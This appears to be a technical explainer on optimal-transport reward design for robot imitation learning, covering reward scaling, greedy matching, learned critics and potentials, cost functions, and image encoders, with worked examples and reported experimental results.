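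Value learning trains a network, often called a critic, to predict the return that will follow a state and action. Its training target is usually the observed reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state. The theory behind this assumes that the expected reward depends only on the current state and action. A transport reward also depends on what the agent does later, so the critic learns an average over what the agent tends to do. If a share $p$ of the agent's episodes stall at position 1, the average reward for reaching it is $-p/6$. This average moves towards 0 as the policy improves, even though the environment has not changed. *FOCUS* (Cândido Ramos, Blondé and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes its critic as a surrogate rather than an exact value function.

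This reward also causes an error in credit assignment. Stalling at position 1 instead of moving on raises the transport cost by 1/3, but it lowers the total reward after that decision by only 1/6. The other 1/6 is deducted from the reward for the step that brought the agent to position 1, even though that step was correct. Most reinforcement learning algorithms evaluate an action only by the rewards that follow it, because an action normally cannot affect earlier rewards. Here it can, so these algorithms count only half of the stall's effect. Crediting every action with the return of the whole episode would avoid the error but make updates noisier.

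Many algorithms also train on transitions from old episodes, with rewards computed when the policy was worse. Chang and colleagues show that if the policy never deteriorates, these old rewards give an upper bound on the current policy's distance from the expert. This justifies reusing them, although the bound becomes looser as they age. Cândido Ramos and colleagues also limit the problem by matching a short window of the agent's steps to several randomly chosen segments of the demonstration, giving most weight to the segments that match most closely. An action can then affect earlier rewards only within its own window.

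A fixed dataset avoids some of these difficulties. In *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, every episode is complete before training starts, so the program computes each reward only once. Labelling a million transitions took about a minute on one graphics card. The same transition can still receive different rewards in different episodes, but the average no longer drifts. On nine locomotion datasets, an agent trained on these rewards from a single demonstration reached a total score of 685.5, against 692.4 for the same algorithm with the true rewards. The reward's dependence on the whole trajectory evidently did not prevent the agent from learning well. But the benchmark is easy to score well on, since cloning the best tenth of the episodes, chosen by their true returns, scored 666.2.

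### Scaling the rewards

Raw transport rewards are awkward to learn from because each row of the plan sums to $1/T$, so the rewards shrink as episodes get longer. If the robot arm's 100 states each match at an average cost of 0.2, every reward is $-0.002$. Multiplying by $T$ gives $-0.2$, the negative of each state's average matching cost, and removes the dependence on episode length.

Most implementations then squash the result with an exponential function:

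$$\tilde r_i = \alpha\, e^{\beta T r_i}$$

A perfect match earns $\alpha$, and a very poor one earns almost nothing. Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020), in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, set $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 5/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates in a state and action together. They measure each coordinate in units of the expert's standard deviation. If every coordinate is off by one unit, the distance is $\sqrt d$ and the reward is $5e^{-5}$, about 0.03. If every coordinate is off by a tenth of a unit, the reward is about 3. Dividing by $\sqrt d$ lets the same settings work for a simple robot with a few coordinates and a humanoid with hundreds.

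*Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning* uses the same form on its locomotion tasks, with $\beta$ equal to 5 divided by the number of action coordinates. It then multiplies all rewards by 1,000 and divides them by the gap between the highest and lowest returns in the dataset. On its maze tasks, it sets $\beta = 1$ and subtracts 2 from each reward instead of rescaling it. These constants came from the learning algorithm's conventions and from trial and error, not from transport theory.

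Squashing changes what the agent optimises. The rewards are now always positive, so the agent can collect more in a longer episode. That suits walking, where an episode ends when the robot falls, but it can discourage an agent from finishing a task quickly. The rewards also no longer add up to minus the transport cost. For the stalled agent with $\alpha = \beta = 5$, the evenly split plan gives rewards of 5, 0.41 and 0.41, a total of 5.8. The exact solver's plan, which puts the whole penalty on one state, gives a total of 10.0. The attempt and its transport cost are the same in both cases, but the totals differ because the exponential reduces the total reward more for two moderate mismatches than for a single large one.

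Cândido Ramos and colleagues explain that a learner might accept this because large costs produce extreme targets for the critic early in training, while rewards near the expert are all close to zero and barely distinguish good behaviour from very good behaviour. Besides the raw cost $L$ and the exponential $e^{-L}$, they consider the reward $-\log(1 - e^{-L} + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. When the cost falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the exponential reward rises by only 0.09, but the logarithmic one rises by about 2.3. All three rank individual steps in the same order but can rank whole episodes differently.

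### Greedy matching pays out during the episode

Dadashi and colleagues avoid the wait for the end of the episode by giving up the best plan. Their method, Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning, treats each expert state as a hole with a capacity of $1/T_E$. When the agent reaches a new state, the method takes these steps:

1. Find the nearest expert state that still has room.
2. Move as much of the agent state's weight there as will fit, and add the distance times that weight to the step's cost.
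3. If the expert state is now full, remove it from the list. If some of the agent state's weight is left over, go back to step 1.
4. Turn the cost into a reward and pay it immediately.

For the robot arm, each of the 100 arm states has weight 0.01 and each of the 80 expert states can hold 0.0125. The first arm state puts its 0.01 in its nearest expert state, which leaves room for 0.0025. If the second arm state is nearest to the same expert state, it puts 0.0025 there and the remaining 0.0075 in the next nearest. Each episode starts with the full list of expert states again.

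The stalled agent earns $(0, 0, -1/3)$ before squashing. Its first visit to position 1 uses up expert state 1, so its second visit can only match expert state 2. Now the whole penalty falls on the decision to stall, and the reward for reaching position 1 no longer depends on the agent's next move. The reward still depends on the past, because the first and second visits to the same position earn different amounts. A critic could in principle account for this if its input included a record of which expert states could still be matched.

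The greedy plan satisfies the marginal constraints, so its cost is at least that of the best plan, and can be higher. Suppose the agent in the example starts at 0, overshoots to 1.4 and steps back to 0.9. The greedy rule matches the state at 1.4 to expert state 1, which is slightly nearer than expert state 2. This leaves expert state 2 for the state at 0.9, a distance of 1.1, and the total cost is $(0 + 0.4 + 1.1)/3 = 0.5$. Swapping the last two matches would reduce it to $(0 + 0.6 + 0.1)/3 \approx 0.23$. An agent that minimises the greedy cost therefore minimises an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance. Dadashi and colleagues also computed the exact distance during training on simulated locomotion tasks, and found that the bound stayed close to it.

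Dadashi and colleagues tested the method in 2020 on six simulated control tasks, keeping only one in every 20 transitions from the demonstrations on all but the shortest task. Its final performance was better than an adversarial method's on four tasks, about equal on one and worse on one, but the adversarial method learned from fewer interactions on three of the six. With a single thinned demonstration, the greedy method made a simulated humanoid run, which no earlier method had done. When they removed the limit on each expert state's capacity, so that the reward depended only on the nearest expert state, performance dropped significantly on three tasks.

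### A learned critic

Another way to get a reward at every step is to learn a function that scores states directly. If the cost is a metric $d$, the transport cost between the agent's states and the expert's equals the largest possible value of

$$\frac{1}{T_E}\sum_j r(y_j) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_i r(x_i)$$

over all functions $r$ that never rise by more than the distance between two states. The function scores the expert's states as high as possible and the agent's as low as possible, within that limit on its slope. Without the limit, it could separate the two by any amount, however close they were.

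In the three-state example, the expression is $\tfrac13[r(0) + r(1) + r(2)] - \tfrac13[r(0) + 2r(1)] = \tfrac13[r(2) - r(1)]$. Positions 1 and 2 are one unit apart, so the best function scores position 2 one point higher than position 1, and the maximum is 1/3, as expected. The function therefore gives the agent a reason to visit a position it has never reached. The transport reward cannot do this because it is defined only for states in the attempt.

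Xiao and colleagues train a neural network to be this function, in a method called Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning. Here, "critic" means the network that supplies the reward, not the one that predicts returns. Each round of training draws a batch of state-action pairs from the agent and another from the expert, and takes one gradient step that widens the gap between their average scores. The policy then takes one step to raise its own score. A hard limit on the slope is difficult to impose on a neural network, so Xiao and colleagues subtract a penalty whenever the score rises too steeply between an agent pair $x$ and an expert pair $y$:

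$$\frac{1}{4\varepsilon}\,\max\bigl(0,\; r(y) - r(x) - d(x,y)\bigr)^2$$

Between updates, the reward is a fixed function of state and action, so it is available immediately and does not depend on the rest of the episode. The instability now comes from the function itself, which changes as the agent improves, much like the discriminator in an adversarial method. According to Zhu and colleagues, success with this type of critic depends on controlling its slope.

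In 2019, Xiao and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, and it came close to expert performance on all of them with one demonstration. On the Reacher task, in which a two-jointed arm must touch a target, generative adversarial imitation learning needed more than 80 demonstrations to do as well. They also plotted both methods' learned rewards for a humanoid over a two-dimensional slice of the space of states and actions. With 25 demonstrations, the discriminator's reward was constant almost everywhere, while the transport critic's reward rose smoothly towards the expert's data. Much of the slice consists of combinations that no humanoid would visit, so the plot shows how the two rewards differ but does not measure how much that difference helps learning.

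### The marginal effect of visiting a state

The critic approximates $-f$, where the dual potential $f$ is the marginal change in the transport cost from adding weight at a state. If a small change in the policy shifts weight between states, the transport cost changes, to first order, by the sum over states of $f$ times the change in weight. A small policy step that raises the average of $-f$ therefore lowers the transport cost. Using the cost of each state's match as the reward gives no such guarantee, because that cost reflects only where the state's weight went in one attempt.

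The Sinkhorn algorithm already computes the potentials, so this reward does not strictly need a neural network. The row update also extends to a state $x$ that the agent never visited:

$$-f(x) = \varepsilon \log \sum_j e^{(g_j - c(x,y_j))/\varepsilon} + \text{constant}$$

The constant is the same for every state, so it does not affect their ranking. For the stalled agent at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, if the value at position 0 is set to zero, the value is 0.15 at position 1 and 0.77 at position 2. The table compares these values with the other rewards, all before squashing.

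| Reward | Position 0 | Position 1, first visit | Position 1, second visit | Position 2, never visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport reward, $\varepsilon$ towards 0 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.17 | undefined |
| Transport reward, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.18 | undefined |
| Nearest-state reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy reward | 0 | 0 | −0.33 | undefined |
| Minus the dual potential, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
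| The same, after correcting for self-matching | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.62 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the transport reward ranks position 0 above position 1, and the potential ranks them the other way round. The potential favours position 1 because the blurred plan sends some weight from position 0 all the way to expert state 2, and extra weight at position 1 could reach that state over a shorter distance. This preference is a side effect of the regularisation. Subtracting the potential for matching the agent's states to themselves, as in the Sinkhorn divergence, removes it. Positions 0 and 1 then tie and only position 2 offers an improvement, which is correct for an agent that has copied everything except the last step.

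### Teaching a humanoid to walk with a potential

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Matched Motion Priors*, trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot with a reward of this kind. The demonstration was a single clip of a person walking forwards for about seven seconds, adapted to the robot's body. The reward scored short histories of ten frames, each described by 239 numbers, with no extra reward for moving forwards. The policy received only the robot's own physical observations and no information about which moment of the clip to copy.

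Training ran 1,024 copies of the robot in parallel. After every 32 steps, the program compared the robots' recent histories with the demonstration, computed the corrected potential from random samples of both, and fitted a neural network to it. Fitting the network only where the robots had been would leave it unreliable in the region they needed to enter next. The full method therefore combines three training signals:

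- The network's scores must differ between histories by the same amounts as the computed potential.
- Its gradient at the robots' current histories must match the potential's gradient.
- Along straight paths from a current history to a matched one, the gradient must equal the displacement from start to end. This technique is called flow matching. The matched histories come both from the demonstration and from the robots' own recent movements, with separate network outputs for the two kinds of match.

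The program then scored all the new histories, subtracted the median, divided by the interquartile range and squashed the result to lie between 0 and 2. Because of this normalisation, the same movement earns less once the robots have generally improved. The policy trained on these rewards with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm.

Zou and colleagues compared this with three simpler versions of their reward, with adversarial motion priors, and with a reward for nearness to the averaged match. To compute that last reward, they find moments in the demonstration that match the robot's preceding nine frames, average the frames that follow those moments, and score the robot by how close it is to that average. They trained every method for 50 million steps with a single random seed. In one condition, each episode started from a random moment of the demonstration, and in the other,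 from the robot's default pose, which is far from anything in the clip. The table gives the forward speed in the second half of ten-second test episodes and the number of falls in 1,024 episodes.

| Reward | Speed from demonstration (m/s) | Falls | Speed from fixed pose (m/s) | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.727 | 0 | 0.338 | 129 |
| Without path training | 0.571 | 0 | 0.147 | 243 |
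| Without path or gradient training | 0.776 | 0 | 0.047 | 315 |
| Potential computed directly, no network | 0.518 | 0 | −0.021 | 196 |
| Adversarial motion priors | 0.478 | 3 | 0.000 | 0 |
| Nearness to the averaged match | 0.000 | 3 | 0.000 | 0 |

Starting from the fixed pose, the robots trained with adversarial motion priors or the averaged match stood still, so they never fell. Only the full method produced walking at a reasonable pace. The walking speed rose from 0.005 m/s after 30 million steps to 0.177 m/s after 40 million and 0.338 m/s after 50 million, and it was still rising when training stopped. Robots trained with some of the other methods might therefore have started walking with more training.

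The averaged match failed because it cancelled out opposite leg movements. At one moment of a stride the left leg swings forwards while the right goes back, and half a cycle later they have swapped. The matching weights were so spread out that the average effectively covered about 240 of 256 demonstration frames in the fixed-pose condition, nearly the whole gait cycle. The target therefore kept only 10 per cent of the size of the demonstrated leg velocities, or 13 per cent when episodes started from the demonstration. The body moves forwards throughout the clip, so the target's forward speed stayed above 0.8 m/s. The resulting target was a body gliding forwards on almost motionless legs. No robot can move that way, but it can match the leg velocities closely by standing still.

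The standard transport reward averages costs instead of states, but this does not always protect it. For squared Euclidean cost and matching weights $p_j$ that sum to one, with $\bar y$ as the weighted average of the expert states,

$$\sum_j p_j \|x - y_j\|^2 = \|x - \bar y\|^2 + \sum_j p_j \|y_j - \bar y\|^2$$

The last term does not depend on $x$, so with fixed weights the expression is smallest when $x$ is exactly at the average. A sharper plan avoids this because its weights are concentrated on one moment of the stride.

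In a potential, the weights change with the state being scored. Zou and colleagues illustrate this with two expert states at $-a$ and $a$ on a line. A reward for nearness to their average is highest at the midpoint. The uncorrected potential has a local minimum at the midpoint if $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $a^2$, so the agent scores higher by moving towards either expert state. With a larger $\varepsilon$, the midpoint scores highest under the potential too.

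When episodes started from the demonstration, the simpler versions also walked without falling. The version with neither path nor gradient training was the fastest, at 0.776 m/s, and it reproduced the range of the leg joints more accurately than the full method, with an average error of 8.7 degrees compared with 10.0. Adding gradient training alone lowered the speed to 0.571 m/s, and adding path training as well raised it to 0.727. The full method was the fastest only when episodes started from the fixed pose, where the robot had to cross a wide gap to reach the demonstrated motion. Even there, path training helped less than the speeds suggest. Over all 1,024 episodes, the robots covered an average of 2.97 metres with path training and 2.42 without it.

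A separate test of the reward networks supports the idea that path training improves the reward in places the robot has not yet reached. Zou and colleagues fitted each network to data from a stationary policy and then used it to score the movements of a walking one. The scores correlated with the computed potential at 0.90 for the full method, 0.46 without path training and 0.62 without path or gradient training. Score accuracy alone did not determine walking speed, because the version without path training walked faster from the fixed pose than the version without either. Agreement between the gradients was 0.83, 0.56 and 0.26 for the same three versions, which matches the order of their walking speeds.

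With one seed and one clip, small gaps between the versions could easily be luck. The difference between walking and standing still is harder to attribute to luck, but it only compares the potential with an adversarial reward and an averaged target. Zou and colleagues did not run the standard transport reward, the greedy reward or Xiao and colleagues' critic on the same robot, so it is unknown whether the potential would beat any of them.

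## Cost functions on states, actions and transitions

The cost function determines what counts as behaving like the expert. If the cost between two different states is zero, the agent can visit one instead of the other without losing any reward.

### One attempt, three sets of rewards

Suppose the demonstration has only two states. The robot hand starts at the bottom (height 0) with its gripper open (opening 1), and ends at the top (height 1) with its gripper closed (opening 0) on the block. The agent goes down with its gripper closed, at $(0, 0)$, and comes up with it half open, at $(1, 0.5)$, so it never picks up the block. Each state has weight 1/2. The designer could compare only the heights, compare only the gripper openings, or add the two differences together:

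$$C_{\text{height}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_{\text{gripper}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_{\text{both}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

With the height cost, the best plan matches the states in order and the rewards are $(0, 0)$, the same as for a perfect copy. With the gripper cost, the best plan matches them in reverse order, pairing the agent's closed gripper at the bottom with the expert's closed gripper at the top, and the agent's half-open gripper with the expert's open one. The rewards are then $(0, -0.25)$. When the cost includes both differences, the best plan matches the states in order again, but the rewards are $(-0.5, -0.25)$. Only this cost penalises the agent for going down with its gripper closed.

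### Euclidean and cosine distance

For states described by measured quantities such as joint angles and speeds, the usual starting point is the Euclidean distance $\|x-y\|$, which is zero only when all the measured quantities match. Squaring it shrinks distances below 1 and enlarges those above 1. An error of 0.1 becomes 0.01, so the agent loses almost no reward by ignoring the expert's fine precision.

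The power to which the distance is raised also affects the transport plan. Suppose the agent visits positions 0 and 1 on a line, and the expert visits 1 and 2. The plan can shift both states by one unit, or leave the state at 1 in place and send the state at 0 to 2. The two plans tie under the Euclidean distance. Under the squared distance, the two small shifts are optimal, with rewards of $(-0.5, -0.5)$. Under the square root of the distance, the one long move is optimal, with rewards of about $(-0.71, 0)$, so the state that exactly matches the expert's gets the maximum reward of 0. An agent trained on the square root loses relatively little reward by staying far from one part of the demonstration if it copies the rest closely.

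The cosine cost compares only the directions of two vectors, not their lengths. Take a state with two coordinates, forward speed in metres per second and knee rotation speed in radians per second. The agent walks at $x = (1, 2)$ and the expert runs at $y = (2, 4)$. Then

$$1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|} = 1 - \frac{2 + 8}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{20}} = 1 - \frac{10}{10} = 0$$

For two velocity vectors that differ by a factor of two, the Euclidean distance is 2.24 but the cosine cost is zero. The cosine cost therefore doesn't penalize the agent for moving faster or slower than the expert, as long as its speeds keep the same proportions. Real states also include quantities that do not grow with speed, such as body height. Adding a height of 1 to both vectors raises the cosine cost, but only to 0.02.

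The cosine cost also depends on where each coordinate has its zero. Suppose the expert's average over the demonstration is $(1.5, 3)$, and the program subtracts this average from every state before comparing them. The agent's state becomes $(-0.5, -1)$ and the expert's $(0.5, 1)$. These vectors point in opposite directions, so the cost rises from 0 to its maximum, 2. The Euclidean distance stays the same because the subtraction moves both points equally. After centring, the agent can no longer ignore speed in general, but it can ignore how far the expert departs from its average.

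Chang and colleagues compared several costs on five simulated locomotion tasks, with ten demonstrations and five random seeds. Their default cost was the square root of the Euclidean distance. The table gives the percentage change in performance when they replaced it with another cost.

| Cost | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | −4.6 | −1.4 | −1.7 | −2.0 | −22.8 |
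| Squared Euclidean | −36.5 | −21.8 | −11.9 | −16.1 | −47.9 |
| Cosine | +0.1 | −10.0 | −4.1 | −2.8 | −34.6 |

Squared distance was the worst choice on every task. Chang and colleagues attribute the better performance of the default square-root cost on the humanoid to its tolerance of large differences in magnitude, since magnitudes vary a lot on that task. But the default's scores there had a standard deviation of about a third of their mean, so its lead over Euclidean and cosine distance could be noise.

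In an earlier ablation, Papagiannis and Li replaced their learned cost with a fixed cosine cost. Training became more stable, but the agents performed poorly. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that the fixed cosine cost alone does not explain this poor performance, since it worked nearly as well as their default on most tasks. The two methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, and Papagiannis and Li's could not reuse old data.

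More recent evidence doesn't clearly favour one cost either. Cândido Ramos and colleagues tested a squared Euclidean cost and a cosine cost, both on standardised coordinates. On a humanoid, the cosine version reached 93 per cent of the expert's return and the squared version 82 per cent. On a model of human legs driven by 152 simulated muscles, the squared version was slightly ahead, with 91 per cent to the cosine version's 89. The two versions also used different formulas to turn costs into rewards, so the cost alone may not explain either gap. When the researchers varied the formula separately, they found that with the cosine cost, a logarithmic formula gave higher average returns on all four tasks, while with the squared cost, an exponential formula did better on three. Changing the cost will therefore probably require retuning the reward formula as well.

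In *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2023) tested the method from *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, which learns from recorded data, with its original cosine cost and with Euclidean distance. They found that the choice significantly affected performance. Cosine has nevertheless become the default in much of this research. Dong and colleagues used it in all their experiments, so their finding that the nearest-state reward is often sufficient for recorded data was tested with only one cost function.

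### Units and standardisation

A Euclidean distance is computed from the squared differences in each coordinate, so it depends on the coordinates' units. Suppose a state contains the hand's position in metres and a joint's rotation speed in degrees per second, and the expert is at $(0.50, 30)$. One attempt is at $(0.20, 30)$, with the hand 30 centimetres from the expert's position. Another is at $(0.50, 31)$, a nearly perfect copy. The distances are 0.30 and 1, so the first attempt gets the better score. If the designer measures rotation speed in radians per second instead, the second distance shrinks to 0.017 and the ranking reverses, even though both attempts are unchanged.

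The standard remedy divides each difference by the expert's standard deviation $\sigma_k$ in that coordinate:

$$d(x,y) = \sqrt{\sum_k \left(\frac{x_k - y_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2}$$

If the expert's standard deviations are 0.1 metres and 20 degrees per second, the cost is now 3 for the miss and 0.05 for the near-copy, whatever units are used.

When Dadashi and colleagues removed this step from their greedy matching method, performance fell sharply on five of their six tasks, all except Hopper. They kept every other setting fixed, including the constants in the exponential that turns costs into rewards. Those constants assume standardised costs, so part of the drop could come from rewards that were squashed too much or too little.

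Standardisation can also give too much weight to coordinates that the expert barely varied. If the expert held its gripper level to within a tenth of a degree, a tilt of 2 degrees has a cost of 20 units, far more than missing the block. That may be right if the gripper carries a full cup, but not if the expert had no reason to tilt it. If a coordinate never varies, the formula divides by zero, which Cândido Ramos and colleagues prevent by adding a small constant to the variance.

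Standardisation also gives every coordinate the same importance. In a state with 76 coordinates, three of which locate a ball, an agent can score well by copying the other 73 and largely ignoring the ball. Zhu and colleagues recommend a cost based on the task's physics or goal when one is available. For the robot arm, such a cost might give extra weight to the distance between gripper and block. This brings back some of the manual design that imitation was meant to avoid, though describing which states are similar is usually easier than writing a full reward function.

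### States, actions or transitions

The designer also has to decide what each row and column of the cost matrix represents. Comparing states alone requires no record of the expert's actions and lets the agent choose its own, but it does not penalize the agent for visiting the same states in a different order. If the expert moves through positions 0, 1 and 2, and the agent moves through 2, 1 and 0, every agent state has an exact match and the total cost is zero.

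Comparing states together with actions comes closer to matching the full occupancy measure, which determines a policy's expected return. Dadashi and colleagues do this by joining each state and action into one vector. The agent can still ignore the order of the pairs, but it has to act as the expert did in each state. This requires a demonstration that includes actions, and it can penalise harmless differences. On the muscle-driven legs, for example, a state has 53 coordinates and an action has 152, so with equal weights the muscle signals would dominate the cost, even though many combinations of muscles produce the same movement.

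When Dadashi and colleagues removed actions from their method, the agents still learned non-trivial behaviour on all six tasks. That version also had to start without the expert's state-action pairs in its training data, so the result doesn't show how much the actions themselves contribute to the cost.

Chang and colleagues instead compare transitions, which are pairs of successive states $(s_t, s_{t+1})$. They give two reasons. First, if only states are compared, many different trajectories have the lowest possible cost, because the states can match perfectly even in the wrong order. Second, matching states is not enough if the true reward depends on actions, and without recorded actions the next state is the best available evidence of what the expert did.

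In the reversed trajectory example, the expert's transitions are $(0,1)$ and $(1,2)$, and the agent's are $(2,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The optimal plan pairs $(2,1)$ with $(1,2)$ and $(1,0)$ with $(0,1)$, each at a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt2$, so the total cost rises from 0 to 1.41.

A transition fixes the order of only two states. If the expert's hand circles to the left and then to the right, returning to the same starting point in between, an agent that makes the circles in the opposite order has the same transitions. Costs over longer windows of frames rule out some of these reorderings. The agent also doesn't need to copy any part of the expert's action that has no effect on the next state, such as how hard the expert tenses two opposing muscles.

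Transitions also distinguish direction much less well when time steps are short. If a hand moves 1 centimetre per step, moving forwards from position 50 gives $(50, 51)$ and moving backwards gives $(50, 49)$. These transitions are only 2 centimetres apart, which is small in a movement that covers a metre. One method compared by Cândido Ramos and colleagues pairs each state with the change to the next state, $s_{t+1} - s_t$, so a designer can scale the change separately to give direction more weight.

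In their main experiments, Chang and colleagues combined the transition cost with the Sinkhorn algorithm and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, either TD3 or DDPG. The demonstrations came from a trained agent and contained no actions. Each learner had one million interactions with the environment and one, four or ten demonstrations. With one demonstration, the TD3 version reached between 95 and 105 per cent of the expert's return on four locomotion tasks and 74 per cent on the humanoid. A state-only version of Dadashi and colleagues' greedy method reached 91 per cent on Hopper, but only 14 per cent on the humanoid and 1 per cent on HalfCheetah.

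These comparisons don't isolate the effect of transitions, because the methods differ in several other ways. A separate test isolates it by switching one method from transitions to single states. With ten demonstrations, performance fell by 34 per cent on Walker2d, a two-legged walker, and changed by less than 1 per cent on the other four tasks. Transitions probably made little difference on those four because the states in these simulators already include velocities, which largely determine the next position. Transitions should matter more when a state contains only positions or is a single camera image.

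Chang and colleagues also checked whether their reward ranks behaviour correctly. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the expert's actions and found that the total transport reward correlated strongly with the true return on every task. This is encouraging, but noisy copies of an expert are an easy test, and an agent that exploits the cost function could fail very differently.

The method was less reliable when Cândido Ramos and colleagues later ran it on new tasks, in a different simulator with eight demonstrations. It reached 93 per cent of the expert's return on Hopper and 88 per cent on Ant, but only 1 per cent on the humanoid. Comparing transitions probably did not cause the low humanoid score, because their own method also compares transitions, as did their version of the greedy method, which reached 40 per cent on the same humanoid.

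### How hard a state is to reach

All these distances can be small even when one state is hard to reach from the other. If a robot in a maze stands 10 centimetres from the expert's position but on the other side of a wall, the Euclidean distance is 0.1 metres, while the shortest route might be 10 metres. A Euclidean reward encourages the robot to press against the wall. A cost based on reachability, meaning how hard it is to get from one state to the other, would encourage it to go around the wall.

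Such a cost lets the agent ignore differences that it could quickly undo. This is sensible for a small detour, but it can also leave a decisive mistake almost unpenalized. For example, a gripper may open or close in a moment, so the cost between its open and closed states is small, even though that difference determines whether the arm holds the block.

A critic that supplies the reward cannot easily use a reachability cost. In theory, the limit on how steeply its scores rise can use any metric $d$. In practice, most programs enforce the limit by penalising the critic wherever the length of its gradient exceeds 1. A gradient measures change per unit of Euclidean distance, so the program ends up enforcing

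$$r(y) - r(x) \le \|x - y\|$$

In the maze, the critic's scores on the two sides of the wall can differ by at most 0.1, so the reward is almost the same on both sides, however long the detour. A cost based on path length would allow a difference of 10.

The dual formula holds for any metric $d$, so Yan and colleagues go too far in concluding that it restricts the designer to Euclidean distance. That restriction comes from the gradient penalty. Xiao and colleagues' pairwise penalty works with any $d$, although it checks only the pairs in each training batch. A true reachability cost isn't a metric, because it depends on direction. For example, knocking over a cup is easier than standing it up again. The single-critic formula does not allow such a cost, but methods that compute a transport plan from a cost matrix do.

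Yan and colleagues therefore work with the plan. Their method, Primal Wasserstein DICE, learns from the expert's states and a fixed dataset of other trajectories that include actions. It works in three stages:

1. Train an encoder $g$ on consecutive states from the dataset. For each state, the encoder learns to pick out the true next state from a batch of next states that followed other states. States that follow one another end up close together.
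2. Find the transport plan and the policy's distribution of states and actions together, subject to the environment's dynamics. Extra penalties keep the solution close to the recorded data.
3. Train the policy by behaviour cloning on the dataset, giving more weight to the actions that the solution favours.

The cost between an agent state $x$ and an expert state $y$ is the sum of $\beta\|g(x) - g(y)\|^2$, where $\beta$ is a constant, and a discriminator term that compares how often the expert and the dataset visit $x$. This term is the same for every $y$, so it cannot change how a fixed trajectory is matched to the expert's, but it does affect which states the policy should visit.

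The learned distance only approximates reachability. It is the same in both directions, so it cannot reflect that knocking over a cup is easier than standing it up. It also depends on the dataset. If no recorded trajectory connects two states, the data contain no direct evidence that the agent could easily move between them.

Yan and colleagues tested the method on four simulated locomotion tasks with three random seeds, and it performed as well as or better than the earlier methods they compared. When they varied the cost, Euclidean distance, cosine distance, the learned distance and the discriminator's term all failed when used alone. The learned distance combined with the discriminator did best, but cosine distance combined with the discriminator also worked well. The experiment therefore supports combining a distance with a discriminator more clearly than it supports using reachability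 instead of cosine distance. These tasks also have no walls, so reachability has little opportunity to help.

They also tested badly chosen coordinates. Standardisation easily corrects a change of units in one coordinate, such as inches to metres, so they multiplied every state by a random matrix, which mixes the coordinates. Their method was generally more robust to this than SMODICE, an earlier method that matches distributions without a distance between states. They did not run their method with a fixed distance on these states, so the test doesn't show how much of the robustness came from the learned cost.

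## Costs computed in learned representations

A robot that learns from video has camera images instead of joint angles and speeds. An image is also a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel, so a program could compute the Euclidean distance between two images directly, but that distance is a poor measure of how well the agent is doing the task. Suppose a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels shows a black block, 10 pixels wide and 10 high, on a white table, with black as 0 and white as 1. If the agent's block is 5 pixels to the side of the expert's, 100 pixels differ and the distance between the images is 10. If it is 10 pixels to the side, the blocks no longer overlap, 200 pixels differ and the distance is 14.1. At 50 pixels the distance is still 14.1, so the agent gets no credit for moving the block closer until it is within 10 pixels. If the block is in exactly the right place but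 dimmer lighting lowers the table's brightness from 1 to 0.8, the distance is 19.9, which is worse than for any misplaced block.

The usual remedy is to pass each image $o$ through an encoder $f$ and apply the cosine cost to the resulting vectors:

$$c(o, o^E) = 1 - \frac{f(o)\cdot f(o^E)}{\|f(o)\|\,\|f(o^E)\|}$$

An encoder should give two images the same vector if they differ only in lighting, but not if they differ in whether the gripper holds the block. If it gave every image the same vector, every attempt would get a perfect score. The encoder's training therefore determines which differences from the expert the agent can ignore. Zhu and colleagues list a poorly specified cost as one of the main ways transport rewards go wrong.

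### Encoders trained on general images and video

The simplest option is to download an encoder and leave it unchanged. Which images get similar representations then depends on the encoder's original training task. A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, learns to name the object in a picture, which requires little information about the object's exact position. MVP (masked visual pre-training) hides most of each video frame and learns to fill in the hidden part, so it has to encode the table's texture as well as the gripper. R3M learns from first-person videos of people, both by placing frames that are close in time close together and by matching videos to text descriptions.

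In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared these encoders under the same transport reward. A simulated robot arm had to push two objects to a goal region, and the user wanted it to push them together, not one at a time. The policy received the true positions of the arm and the objects, so the choice of encoder affected only the reward. The arm succeeded in about 70 per cent of trials with the true reward, but barely exceeded 10 per cent with any of the three downloaded encoders.

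The transport reward was nearly uncorrelated with the true reward. Across 100 videos, the average rank correlation between them was −0.10 with MVP, −0.09 with the ImageNet encoder and 0.03 with R3M. Training MVP further on images from the task raised its correlation to only 0.19. The transport plans help explain these low correlations. With MVP, the plan spread each frame's weight over much of the demonstration, as a very large $\varepsilon$ would, whether the video showed behaviour the user liked or disliked.

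*Teach a Robot to FISH* had already reported near-zero success in manipulation with a transport reward computed from MVP features. Tian and colleagues suspect that features suited to reconstructing pixels do not single out what matters in a task. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

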